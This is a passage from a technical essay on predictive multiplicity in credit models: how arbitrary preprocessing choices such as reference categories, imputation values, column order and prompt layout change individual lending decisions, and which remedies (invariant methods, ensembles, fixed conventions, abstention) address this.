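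In their review, Ganesh and colleagues give two formulas for multiplicity, and only one gives different values for these applicants. One is the entropy of the models' average prediction, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The average is 50% for both applicants, so both have the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The other is the variance of the models' predictions, which is 0 for the first applicant and 0.25 for the second.

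### Intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices

Ganesh and colleagues also divide developers' choices into three kinds. An intentional choice is one the developer makes to achieve a desired outcome, with an understanding of its effect. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, or the developer has no alternative, and its effect is unknown. An arbitrary choice has an effect that nobody can determine in advance, so the developer usually learns of it only after training. Their standard example is a random seed. They add that few choices belong entirely to one kind, which is also true of preprocessing:

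| Choice | When it is intentional | When it is conventional | When it is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference category | The developer picks B because its average is in the middle, which reduces the error | The software drops the first category in its list | The developer picks A or C without knowing whose predictions will move |
| Mean imputation | The developer compares several methods and finds that the mean works best with a marker for gaps | The developer uses the mean because most people do | The mean and the median predict equally well, and the developer picks one |
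| Stop-word list | The developer keeps "not" because loan notes contain negations | The developer uses the library's standard list | The developer picks one of several similar lists |

All three are probably conventional most of the time. Ganesh (2026) notes in *From Decisions to Multiplicity* that research on data processing still lags behind research on training, so developers understand few preprocessing choices well enough to make them intentionally.

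The division depends on what the developer knew and wanted, so it does not determine whether the resulting variation is arbitrary. A convention may have good reasons that the developer never learned. A developer can also act intentionally for a bad purpose, for example by searching for the encoding that leads to the most refusals for people from one district.

### The argument from justification

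Suppose Dana learns that the lender refused her because it filled in her income with the median, and that an equally good pipeline using the mean would have approved her. Her complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. An equally well supported pipeline would have decided otherwise.
2. Nothing justifies preferring the pipeline that the lender used.
3. Someone who makes a consequential decision about a person owes that person a reason that does not equally support the opposite decision.
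4. The decision is therefore not justified to that person.

Black and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model would approve, and ask why she must be subject to the first. When several models are equally accurate, accuracy gives the lender no reason to choose one over another. Accuracy used to seem a sufficient answer because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate.

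Black and colleagues support the third premise mainly with two American laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Both require lenders to tell unsuccessful applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this is a duty to explain a decision, not to justify the method behind it. A lender has to justify its method only when someone shows that the method puts a protected group at a disadvantage. They read the duty to explain as indirectly requiring lenders to have good reasons, which is plausible but weaker than the premise.

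They also do not draw the conclusion in its general form. They think a developer can restore the justification by adopting and documenting further criteria for choosing a model.

### Whether the other pipeline was equally well supported

Black and colleagues state that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that would reverse a given person's prediction. The table of five borrowers shows why. All three pipelines refused Jack, who did default. Pipeline A's only mistake was refusing Femi. If it were changed to lend to both Femi and Jack, it would correct that mistake but make a new one, so its accuracy would still be 80%.

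If such a model satisfied the first premise, everyone would have the same complaint, including people whom any sensible lender would refuse. "Equally well supported" must therefore mean more than equally accurate. A reasonable requirement is that a competent developer could have defended the alternative without knowing how it would treat this person. An exception written for Jack doesn't meet that requirement. Mean and median imputation can both meet it, as can using A or C as the reference category, so preprocessing provides some of the clearest cases for the argument.

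It can be hard to show that a real-world difference is arbitrary. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the assessments were arbitrary. That follows only if the bureaus had similar information, as Black and colleagues assume. A difference would not be arbitrary if, for example, it arose because one bureau had a record of a missed payment and another did not.

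Arbitrary differences between models' scores also may not carry over into decisions when a person reads the score and then decides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has largely lacked evidence on whether they do. Its field experiment in college admissions tested this by showing reviewers scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random.

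### Reasons that accuracy leaves out

Two pipelines can be equally accurate and still differ in ways that matter to the decision. Deleting "not" from loan notes might leave overall accuracy unchanged if few notes contain it, but a lender has an obvious reason to keep a word that can show whether someone is missing payments.

Black and colleagues propose that developers write such reasons into a "meta-rule", a set of criteria that a model must meet. In their example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The developer should also record practical limits such as time and money, so that others can judge whether the search for better alternatives was reasonable.

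Discrimination law can also give a lender a reason to choose A over C as the reference category. Suppose most people in district B belong to an ethnic minority. The lender would then refuse many of them using C but approve them using A, with equally accurate predictions. The official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Black and colleagues cite, treats a practice as discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender could meet its own needs equally well by less harmful means. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) note in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that an American executive order has since told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but they expect the threat of liability to remain.

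This answers many complaints, but not all. Black and colleagues think it unlikely that only one model will meet a meta-rule. In their example, if B's residents are no different from anyone else, no criterion favours A or C. The developer also needs to set the criteria before seeing the results, because someone who picks a pipeline first and then looks for its virtues can justify almost any choice.

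### People close to the threshold

Another objection is that the choice of pipeline mostly affects borderline cases. Dai and colleagues study how likely a person's prediction is to change across a very broad Rashomon set, meaning the set of models whose accuracy is within a margin of the best possible. They count every possible way of assigning yes-or-no predictions to N people as a separate model, which gives 2ᴺ models before filtering by accuracy.

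In a small example, three applicants have true default risks of 49%, 40% and 10%. The best prediction for each is that they will repay. Predicting default instead adds 0.02 expected mistakes for the first applicant, 0.2 for the second and 0.8 for the third. If the margin allows 0.25 extra expected mistakes in total, four of the eight possible models are good enough: the best one, one that changes only the first prediction, one that changes only the second, and one that changes both. Half of the good models therefore predict default for the first applicant, half predict it for the second, and none predict it for the third.

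Dai and colleagues find that how likely a person's prediction is to change depends on how certain it is and on features of the dataset. They also ask whether arbitrariness is harmful if only very uncertain predictions change. It hardly harms a lender, because lending and refusing have almost the same expected value near the threshold.

The applicant's position is different, because a borderline refusal still denies her the whole loan. Being borderline, she has less ground to complain that the lender turned away an obviously good borrower, but her complaint under the argument from justification is stronger, because the lender had barely more reason to refuse her than to approve her.

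Changing a preprocessing choice can change which of two borrowers is ranked as riskier, whereas moving the approval threshold cannot. In the table of five borrowers, pipeline A rated Femi riskier than Hugo and refused Femi but not Hugo, while pipeline C did the reverse. Every lender needs a threshold, and some applicants will always narrowly miss it. A lender with a strict threshold can tell Femi that everyone it approved had a lower predicted risk, but his closeness to the threshold doesn't explain why his predicted risk is higher than Hugo's.

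Some of the language models' confident answers also changed when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the tables, so changes are not limited to borderline cases. People in rare categories, such as the House members who were their state's only representative, may be affected disproportionately. Dai and colleagues think it may be unfair in itself for some groups to face more arbitrariness than others, and Ganesh and colleagues link this disparity to the scarcity of data about underrepresented groups.

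### Whether a convention is a reason

A lender who always uses A as the reference category could reply that it applies the same published rule to everyone. This counts against switching to C for one applicant, though it doesn't show that A was originally a better choice than C. People can plan around an established convention, and an auditor can check whether the lender followed it.

The reply works only if the convention is stable and people can find out what it is. Applicants can't plan around a software default that nobody at the lender knows about. The default may also be less stable than it looks, since renaming a district can change who gets a loan if the software uses the first district in alphabetical order as the reference. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* adds that every update to a model involves new choices.

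Predictability also does not make a rule fair, as the convention of counting patients with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers showed. At most, a convention is a reason to keep using one of several equally good options, and it no longer applies once there is evidence that another option is better.

### Whether a private lender owes anyone a reason

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman reject the third premise for employers and private lenders. In a 2022 article, they argue that a lender who follows an algorithm is following a rule, so calling its decision arbitrary most plausibly means that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly. An applicant who objects on that ground is claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty.

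Their argument is even stronger when two pipelines are equally accurate, because either one serves the lender's aims equally well. They accept that a lender can wrong an applicant by discriminating or by breaking a promise about how it will decide. In those cases, though, the wrong lies in the discrimination or the broken promise, not in the arbitrariness.

Black and colleagues reply that American credit laws are meant to guard against arbitrary decisions by private lenders, even when the applicant can go elsewhere. Creel and Hellman answer this kind of evidence by arguing that a duty to explain refusals does not prove a general right to non-arbitrary treatment, because the duty also helps applicants correct false records, improve their chances next time, and detect discrimination.

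The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose view Black and colleagues discuss, holds that nobody is entitled to have the lender choose a particular model over an equally accurate one. That seems right, and it means Dana is not entitled to the mean-imputation pipeline in particular. Dana may still be entitled to know why the lender uses the median.

The third premise is more convincing when the decision-maker is a public body. Creel and Hellman deal mainly with hiring and lending, where an applicant can usually apply elsewhere, but a welfare recipient whom Rotterdam's fraud model picked for investigation had no such option. Black and colleagues note that governments have a special legal duty to decide consistently. Ganesh and colleagues regard arbitrariness as most serious in fields such as law and medicine, where a person often gets one high-stakes decision and has no equivalent alternative.

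### Exclusion by many decision-makers

Creel and Hellman argue that the main wrong is systematic exclusion. If one lender's flawed model refuses Dana, she can apply to another lender, but if every lender uses the same model, the same flaw keeps her from borrowing at all. Excluding her from such an important part of life requires a justification. There is none if the rule is arbitrary, and even a rule that serves the lenders well may not be justified if the harm is great enough.

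This can happen without a single dominant supplier. Creel and Hellman expect models that different companies train on the same data to make many of the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested this and found that sharing training data often made outcomes more uniform across decision-makers, while sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt) did not always do so. Ganesh and colleagues link uniformity to conventional choices, because developers who follow the same habits produce models that behave alike.

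Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without a job as a variety of algorithms would. Suppose there are three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate comes last and is not hired in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and the candidate is not hired in 12. The chance of not being hired is one in three either way. With separate rankings, someone whom both firms rank second can end up without a job.

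Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. More people then get an offer from at least one firm when the algorithms differ. They consider a fixed cutoff unrealistic for jobs, since it assumes that variety creates vacancies. It is more realistic for loans, because a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more has no fixed number of loans to make, unless it runs short of money. Variety among lenders could therefore let more people get a loan, although some of the extra loans would go to people whose risk one lender had underestimated.

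Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection to shared algorithms, that nobody discovers the mistakes. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so if all lenders refuse people in district B, none of them will find out if that was a mistake. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a series of 1,000 decision-makers who each choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared the same records, an unlucky start could put them all off the better option. Their combined evidence was more likely to identify the better option when they were divided into groups with separate records.

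### One coin toss and a hundred shared defaults

Suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between A and C as the reference category. It lands on C, so the lender refuses people in B. In another market, a hundred lenders have the same data and threshold, and all use software that makes C the reference by default. All hundred refuse people in B.

By the argument from justification, the lender with the coin and each of the hundred lenders are in the same position, because any reason they could give people in B would have supported A equally well. The lender with the coin may even have the better excuse, since it knew it was making a choice and can say so, while the hundred may never have noticed they were making one. The default's only advantage is some predictability.

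Creel and Hellman's view distinguishes the two cases. People in B can go from the first lender to a competitor. If a hundred lenders each tossed their own coin, an applicant who tried three of them would have a one in eight chance of three refusals. With the shared default, all hundred would refuse that applicant. This seems the better account of how much harm is done. It also explains why the conduct of a single lender can't settle the matter, since each of the hundred did no more than the lender with the coin, but together they closed the market to a whole district.

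Real lenders would have less in common than this. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 4 and 6 predicted late payments instead of all being 5, about 69 of the hundred lenders would refuse people in B with C as the reference, where the prediction is 5.375, and about 31 would with A as the reference, where it is 4.625. Each applicant would still lose about 38 possible lenders because of the default, rather than all hundred. With 1,000 past borrowers in each district instead of 10, each would lose about three.

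A shared default has one advantage over a hundred separate coin tosses, which would have no common cause to find. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination and similar problems may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. Whoever maintains the software could correct the default once for all hundred lenders, if someone noticed the problem and the lenders retrained their models.

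### When to prefer consistency or diversity

Reducing arbitrary variation within one system can conflict with preserving variety between systems, as Gur-Arieh and Lee examined in 2025. If every lender removes arbitrary choices by adopting the same standard, applicants get more consistent answers but have less chance of a different answer from another lender. In their study of imputation, Ganesh and colleagues warn that no level of multiplicity is best in every setting, and that always reducing it could do harm.

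Whether a person has a real alternative is a reasonable guide to whether arbitrary variation wrongs them. Black and colleagues favour consistency when a central authority makes the decision, as with a government benefit. For lending and hiring by independent companies, they see some value in models that differ, because an applicant who fails with one company may succeed with another. A hospital patient's treatment should not depend on how someone filled in a missing blood pressure reading. Two banks, however, can disagree about the same borrower without wronging her.

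Diversity among lenders' pipelines helps only people about whom good models disagree. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes structural biases that cause all equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky. If every defensible way of encoding jobs and filling in missing incomes leads lenders to refuse a creditworthy driver, varying their pipelines will not get her a loan. Removing arbitrary variation would not end her systematic exclusion either, because that variation does not cause it.

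## Removing the dependence or averaging over it

If a preprocessing choice changes people's results for no good reason, the developer can address the problem before anyone gets a decision. One remedy is an invariant method, which gives the same output for any of a set of equivalent representations. The developer can also average the outputs of several pipelines, or fix one option in advance and document it. These remedies are for choices that have no right answer. A lender with a reason to keep "not" in loan notes should keep it rather than average over pipelines with and without it.

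### Penalties that treat all categories alike

In the late-payment example, the ridge penalty pulled predictions towards the reference district, so people in B got a loan with A as the reference but not with C. The developer can avoid this by giving every district its own column and penalising all three coefficients. The quantity to minimise is then

10(a + b₁ − 2)² + 10(a + b₂ − 5)² + 10(a + b₃ − 8)² + 10(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)

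Renaming the districts only rearranges the terms, so it cannot change the predictions. The minimum is at a = 5, where each prediction is halfway between the district's own average and 5. The predictions are therefore 3.5, 5 and 6.5 under any labelling, the same values that appear in the earlier table.

B's prediction is exactly 5, and the lender refuses only predictions above 5, so people in B get their loans. This result no longer depends on the labels, but one extra late payment by any of the 30 past borrowers would have pushed B's prediction above the threshold.

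*Fitted value shrinkage* proposes a more general solution, which is to penalise the predictions instead of the coefficients. The developer minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared distances between the predictions and the overall average)

The result is a weighted average of two familiar predictions:

γ × (prediction without a penalty) + (1 − γ) × (overall average), where γ = 1/(1 + λ)

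The unpenalised prediction and the overall average are the same under any coding that an analyst can reverse with a linear transformation, so their weighted average is too. In the district example, λ = 1 gives γ = ½ and again yields 3.5, 5 and 6.5. Unlike the penalty on three columns, this method still gives the same answer if the developer switches to effect coding.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 100 cases, 25 numerical variables and three categorical variables of five levels each. They fitted every model with the first level of each categorical variable as the reference, then again with the second, third and fifth levels, respectively. The first coding suited ridge and the lasso because it made many of the true coefficients zero. Under the second coding, these methods generally had larger errors than the invariant method, whose errors did not change.

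The new, invariant method was not always more accurate than the lasso. In the setting with the strongest effects, changing the coding raised the lasso's average squared error from 0.449 to 0.474, still slightly below the new method's constant 0.479. One variant of the new method was not invariant, because it set γ using a noise estimate from a ridge regression, which depends on the coding. Its error rose from 0.566 to 0.621.

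The researchers also predicted natural gas consumption in several US states from 138 observations, first with New York as the reference state and then with California. The table gives the average squared prediction error over 50 splits of the data.

| Method | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value shrinkage | 5.256 | 5.256 |
| Ridge | 5.291 | 5.356 |
| Lasso | 5.125 | 5.289 |
| Standardised group lasso | 5.158 | 6.755 |

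These errors are averages, so they show that ridge and lasso predictions changed but not how much any single prediction changed. The formula for fitted value shrinkage guarantees that none of its predictions changed.

### The coding problem in the group lasso

The group lasso keeps or drops all the columns of a categorical variable together. *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* explains that the ordinary version still depends on the coding because it penalises the size of the coefficients. Penalising the variable's contribution to the predictions instead removes the dependence, provided the analyst first subtracts the average contribution. Without that subtraction, the method would also penalise part of the intercept, which is meant to be unpenalised.

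The change also affects how the method treats rare categories. Suppose one category contains 1/2 of the cases and has a coefficient of 1, while another contains 1/8 and has a coefficient of −2. The ordinary penalty uses squared coefficients, so the second category counts four times as much as the first. The corrected penalty multiplies each square by the category's share of cases, so the two count equally (1 × 1/2 = 4 × 1/8). In simulations where category sizes ranged from 9 to 339, the correction noticeably reduced the error in the estimated coefficients. The benefit disappeared when the categories were nearly equal in size.

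The note also proves that dividing each category's column by the square root of the number of cases in that category, and then centring the columns, has exactly the same effect as the matrix calculation, which takes more computation. The equivalence does not hold for the sparse group lasso, which adds a penalty on individual coefficients.

Although the standardised group lasso uses a similar correction, it had the largest change in the natural gas data, probably because the model let the effect of cold weather differ between states. Reference coding records each state's weather effect as a difference from the reference state's effect. Changing the reference moves part of the weather effect from one group of columns to another, and the method penalises the groups separately.

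### Invariant methods can disagree with each other

In the earlier table of 800 borrowers, 10% of drivers and 50% of the two welders defaulted, against 5% overall. Fitted value shrinkage with γ = ½ moves every job halfway to the overall rate, so it predicts 7.5% for drivers and 27.5% for welders. Smoothed target encoding with m = 100 moves small groups much closer to the overall rate, and predicts 7.5% for drivers and 5.9% for welders. Neither result depends on the names or order of the jobs, but a lender with a threshold of 10% would refuse welders under the first method and accept them under the second. The developer still has to decide how far to trust two past cases, but that is a question about evidence rather than alphabetical order.

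A method can also be invariant to too much. Suppose a record has three yes-or-no fields and the borrower defaults whenever the first is "yes". A method that only counts the "yes" answers is unaffected by the order of the fields, but it also discards which field each answer came from, so it can classify at most six of the eight possible records correctly. An invariant method has to ignore a reordering of the columns that is the same for every borrower, but still respond when two values are swapped within one borrower's record, because that changes the facts.

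### Why two imputation methods are different

Codes 1 and 3 for "driver" carry the same information, so a developer can reasonably require the same output from both. Imputed incomes of 40 and 26 thousand, however, are different estimates of what Dana earns, and a model that uses income should normally respond to the difference. No key converts one estimate into the other, so imputation methods have no general symmetry that an invariant method could use.

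Suppose a developer fills every gap in an income column with the same number and adds a marker column that is 1 where the value was missing. The choice of number then does not affect the predictions of a linear model without a penalty. Changing it from a mean of 30 to a median of 25 only subtracts 5 times the marker from the income column, which is a reversible recoding like a change of reference category.

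In the earlier example of five borrowers, those who stated their income fit the line 11 − 0.2 × income exactly, and the one who left it blank made 10 late payments. With the marker, the model predicts 10 for Dana whether the developer fills in the mean or the median, compared with 6.0 or 6.9 without it. Her prediction no longer depends on the fill value, but it depends entirely on the one past borrower who left income blank. The exception does not cover nearest-neighbour imputation or chained equations, which fill in different values for different people.

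### How much averaging can reduce

When no invariant method exists, the developer can run several pipelines and average their scores. The result is an ensemble. Suppose each of m pipelines gives Dana a score with variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

variance of the average = (mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²)/m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

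If the scores are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/m. Otherwise the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows the standard deviation of the average when a single pipeline's standard deviation is 6 percentage points.

| Pipelines | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

When pipelines' scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them does no better than averaging two independent ones. Scores are correlated when the pipelines share something, such as training data or a processing step. If a developer averages over nine encodings but fills in Dana's income with the median in all of them, averaging cannot remove the median's effect. Mertens and colleagues got close to the ideal rate with up to 1,000 imputations because they drew new random values for each one.

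*RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) describes combining the decisions of competing models as the main strategy against predictive multiplicity. It cites Long and colleagues, who showed that the probability of a large deviation in the averaged prediction falls exponentially with the number of models. Under a standard bound for independent scores between 0 and 1, the average of m scores is more than t away from its expected value with probability at most 2exp(−2mt²). For a deviation of 0.1, the bound is 27% with 100 models and 0.5% with 300. *RashomonGB* also cites a finding that random forests, which average many trees, had a smaller spread of competing scores than single decision trees.

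A stable score does not guarantee a stable decision. If the long-run average of Dana's scores is exactly at the threshold, about half of all ensembles will refuse her, no matter how many pipelines each contains.

### Choosing which pipelines to average

Suppose a lender refuses applicants who score 0.5 or more, and four defensible pipelines give an applicant scores of 0.42, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.48. The average is 0.515, so the lender refuses. Adding a fifth defensible pipeline, which gives 0.40, lowers the average to 0.492, and the applicant gets the loan. Adding a near copy of the pipeline that gave 0.61 then raises the average to about 0.512, and the lender refuses again.

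Developers who average over pipelines therefore still make an arbitrary choice about which pipelines to include. The more they include, the less one additional pipeline can change the average. If 81 pipelines average 0.515, adding an 82nd can't bring the average below 0.5, even if it scores 0. But developers seldom add pipelines one at a time. The 81 come from four choices with three options each, so a fourth way of filling in missing values adds 27 pipelines at once. If those 27 average less than 0.455, the overall average falls below 0.5 and the decision reverses.

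The list of pipelines also determines how much each method counts in a simple average. Five versions of nearest-neighbour imputation and one of chained equations give nearest neighbours five-sixths of the influence, although nobody may have intended that. A developer can average within each family of methods first and then across families, but someone has to define the families. Simson and colleagues showed how easily a developer can pick a flattering evaluation from many, and a developer could pick a convenient list of pipelines the same way. Writing down the list and weights before seeing any scores prevents this. For decisions with serious consequences, an outside body could set them. Every pipeline on the list should also be good enough to use alone, since a poor one makes the average worse.

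Some preprocessing choices have a finite number of equivalent versions, so predictions can be averaged over all of them. With three districts there are three possible reference categories, and the ridge predictions averaged over all three are 3.875, 5 and 6.125. Relabelling the districts cannot change these averages, so averaging over a complete set of equivalent versions is also an invariant method. The symmetric penalty gives 3.5, 5 and 6.5, which are closer to the districts' own averages.

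The lender also has to choose between averaging scores and counting votes. If three pipelines give 0.51, 0.52 and 0.10, the majority vote is to refuse, but the average score of 0.38 is well below the threshold for refusal. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, with an odd number of models, the majority verdict on a case cannot change if more than half of the models give the same verdict under every permitted variation of the input. This condition is hard to meet, given how many classifications changed in every model when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the tables.

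### The cost of an ensemble

Training 81 pipelines with 20 seeds each produces 1,620 models. The lender has to store them all with their fill values and encodings, and run Dana's record through every one. Explaining a refusal also becomes harder, because one pipeline may have lowered her score because of her job and another because of her missing income. Linear models that all use the same columns are an exception, since averaging their predictions is the same as averaging their coefficients, and the result is one linear model.

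A developer can also train a simpler model to imitate the ensemble. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report on a neural network for tables, describes a tool that converts the network's predictions for a given dataset into a small network or a set of trees with similar performance. Each prediction then takes less computation, but a model with similar overall performance can still give some people different results, so the conversion can bring back some of the differences that the averaging removed.

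### Averaging inside tabular foundation models

Some tabular foundation models average over preprocessing variants automatically. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables. It takes past borrowers' records and outcomes together with Dana's record and predicts her outcome without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that TabPFN is insensitive by design to the order of rows but not of columns, so the software averages over shuffled columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the third version, in which ensemble members also use different transformations of the data, including several kinds of scaling. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) reports that the default is eight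 passes, each on a randomly reordered and preprocessed copy of the data. *TabPFN-2.5* had already added transformations partly to make the members more diverse, which should lower the correlation between them. TabPFN-3 also receives a marker for each missing value, so users don't have to fill gaps beforehand.

Eight passes cover very few of the possible versions, since a table with ten columns has 3,628,800 column orders. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), which adapts the method to predict several outcomes at once, uses up to 32 versions made by rotating the columns, rotating the class labels and optionally applying a power transformation. A table with five columns and two classes has 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 such versions, which include only 5 of the 120 possible column orders.

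Published tests have mostly measured how averaging affects overall performance, and the gains are small. *TabPFN-MT* reports a marginal but consistent improvement. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) found that averaging over column orders helped TabPFN v2 less than it helped the first version. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which used TabPFN to explain predictions, increasing the ensemble from one member to eight lowered the error in one experiment from 1.137 to 1.135 and raised the running time from 33 seconds to almost two minutes.

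These results do not show how averaging affects individual outputs, which it can make much more stable without changing accuracy, as in Mertens and colleagues' study. A developer who looked only at these results might switch the averaging off to save time. Accuracy is also a poor guide for a developer choosing a single version to keep. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026), TabPFN-3's accuracies on a chemical dataset were within 0.2 percentage points of each other whether the data was left unchanged or given any of three transformations. The reported variation around each accuracy was more than 2 points.

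TabPFN's default averaging does not remove all dependence on column order. *Robustness is Important* (2025) tested TabPFN with default settings on simulated data with ten variables. Reordering the columns changed the average error by 2.8% with 10 training examples and 0.75% with 4,000. For a random forest, the change was 0.01%. Individual predictions may have changed more than the average error did.

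The remaining variation can affect comparisons between methods. *GOTabPFN* (2026), which proposes a way of ordering columns, reran its best configuration on a colon cancer dataset with ten different TabPFN seeds. Accuracy ranged from 86.56% to 88.18% and averaged 87.19%. The paper concludes that its result is not due to a lucky seed, but it uses the highest of the ten accuracies, 88.18%, to compare itself with other methods. The average is below the closest competitor's 87.85%.

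### Building the invariance into the model

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reordered the columns of 49 datasets and found that TabPFNv2 gave the same label 98.2% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 90.4% on a dataset about printing faults and 78.0% on the worst dataset, where the model was right only about a fifth of the time. For Mitra, which has no information about column position, agreement was at least 99.5%.

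They also report that column order can change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. That figure probably overstates the effect, because it is the gap between the best and worst of 15 trials that used five different divisions of the data as well as different column orders.

Biloš and colleagues argue that it is better to build invariance into a model than to average over column orders. They removed the parts of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 that encode column position and found almost no loss of accuracy. The edited TabPFNv2 is unaffected when columns move in fixed pairs, and the edited TabICLv2 is unaffected when all columns shift round in a circle. Neither passed any of nine tests under arbitrary reordering, so the results support a narrower claim than the exact column invariance described in the paper's summary. Only an older model, TabICLv1, became fully invariant through such an edit, and it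 lost 15 points of accuracy.

Training an invariant model from the start reduced accuracy less. A version of TabICLv1 insensitive to column and class order scored 2.6 points lower than the ordinary version. Mitra was about as accurate as the other models, so the loss seems to depend on the rest of the design.

Biloš and colleagues found a simpler way to remove the effect of class order, and it works with existing models. The user asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class and compares the answers. On the datasets with more than two classes, the predictions were the same under any class order and accuracy did not fall, but a problem with ten classes needs ten runs.

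### Prompts

A lender that uses a language model could write Dana's record as a list, as sentences and as a JSON object, and average the three probabilities of refusal. The theory is the same as for other pipelines, and so is the problem of choosing which versions to average. If one layout gives almost everyone a higher probability of refusal, including it raises almost everyone's average.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested language models on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It compared their answers with the majority answer over several paraphrases of each question. In nine of ten model configurations, the share of answers in each of three classes changed by at most 3.1 percentage points. For the smallest model, one class fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, so majority voting must have changed the result for at least 8.7% of questions.

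The comparison does not show whether the vote is more stable than a single answer. Testing that would require two separate sets of paraphrases for each question. If the two majority answers agree more often than two single answers do, voting has reduced the dependence on wording. For decisions about people's records, a similar test could use two sets of table layouts.

Telling the model to ignore the irrelevant feature is easier but unreliable. *Robustness is Important* measured how much GPT-4o-mini's average error changed when the examples in its prompt were shuffled. Adding a sentence saying that the order had no meaning reduced the change from 69% to 44% with 10 examples, but raised it from 2% to 6% with 500. Part of that increase may come from the added sentence itself, because the original prompt did not contain it.

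Consistency training aims to make the model itself less sensitive to preprocessing. During training, the developer shows the model the same record in several forms and penalises differences between its answers. There is little direct evidence for decisions about tables, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how far greater stability under one kind of change might carry over to another. The developers of two of their decision models, Clef and Kev-27B, started with the ordinary language model Qwen3.8-27B and trained it further using scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities rather than consistency.

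The models with further training, Clef, Kev-27B and Jev, were much more stable when the question changed. Renaming or reordering the possible answers altered 2% to 8% of their classifications, compared with 14% to 30% for the ordinary models with downloadable weights. The training made no difference to the effect of table layout, since rewriting the tables changed about 32% of the classifications by Clef, Kev-27B and Qwen alike. A developer who wants consistency across layouts would therefore probably have to include different layouts in the training and test the model on layouts it has not seen.

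### Fixing a convention

Clef is stable partly because its software sorts the possible answers before the model reads them, so a lender gets the same result whether it writes "refuse or lend" or "lend or refuse". A developer can also sort columns alphabetically, which takes almost no effort and removes the dependence on the order in which they arrive.

The sorted order is as arbitrary as any other. A model may favour whichever option comes first, as GPT-6 Luna Decisions did. If a lender sorted the options for such a model alphabetically, using "lend" and "refuse" or "approve" and "decline" would favour applicants, but using "grant" and "decline" would put refusal first. Every applicant would get a repeatable answer, but that answer could depend on the lender's choice of words.

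A fixed random seed has the same limitation. If 45% of seeds lead to a refusal for Dana and the lender always uses seed 42, she gets the same answer every time, but that answer still depends on the arbitrary choice of 42. Averaging over many seeds would take into account that 55% of them favour her.

A preprocessing convention prevents a loan officer from resubmitting an application in different layouts until the model gives the answer the officer wants. The convention has to settle details that developers often leave to software, such as the reference category, the order of columns and options, the treatment of new categories, and the version of each package. It also has to specify whether it fixes a rule or a value. "Fill gaps with the median income" gives a new number whenever the lender retrains the model, while "fill gaps with 26 thousand" keeps the same number but becomes outdated as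 wages rise.

The documentation should also list the defensible preprocessing options that the lender rejected. An auditor can then run them on the same applicants and see which applicants would have received a different decision.

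## Deciding cases on which equally accurate versions disagree

A lender can run the alternative pipelines before it decides and find the applicants whose result depends on which one it uses. For these applicants, it can abstain from an automatic decision and pass the case to a person, give the most favourable result that any pipeline produces, or draw lots. In the earlier table of five borrowers, these remedies would affect only Femi, Grace and Hugo, because all three pipelines lent to Ines and refused Jack.

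### When to abstain

Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed selective ensembles, which give an answer only if enough of their models agree. A statistical test can set the required majority. Suppose a lender trains ten models and compares their votes with ten tosses of a fair coin. The coin would split at least 9 to 1 about 2% of the time, and at least 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. If the lender accepts only majorities that the coin would produce less than 5% of the time, at least nine of the ten models must agree. With 20 models, at least 15 must agree.

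Cooper and colleagues make no prediction for a person when self-consistency, the probability that two models give that person the same prediction, is below a chosen level. With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, their ensemble gives a prediction only if at most 14 models differ from the majority.

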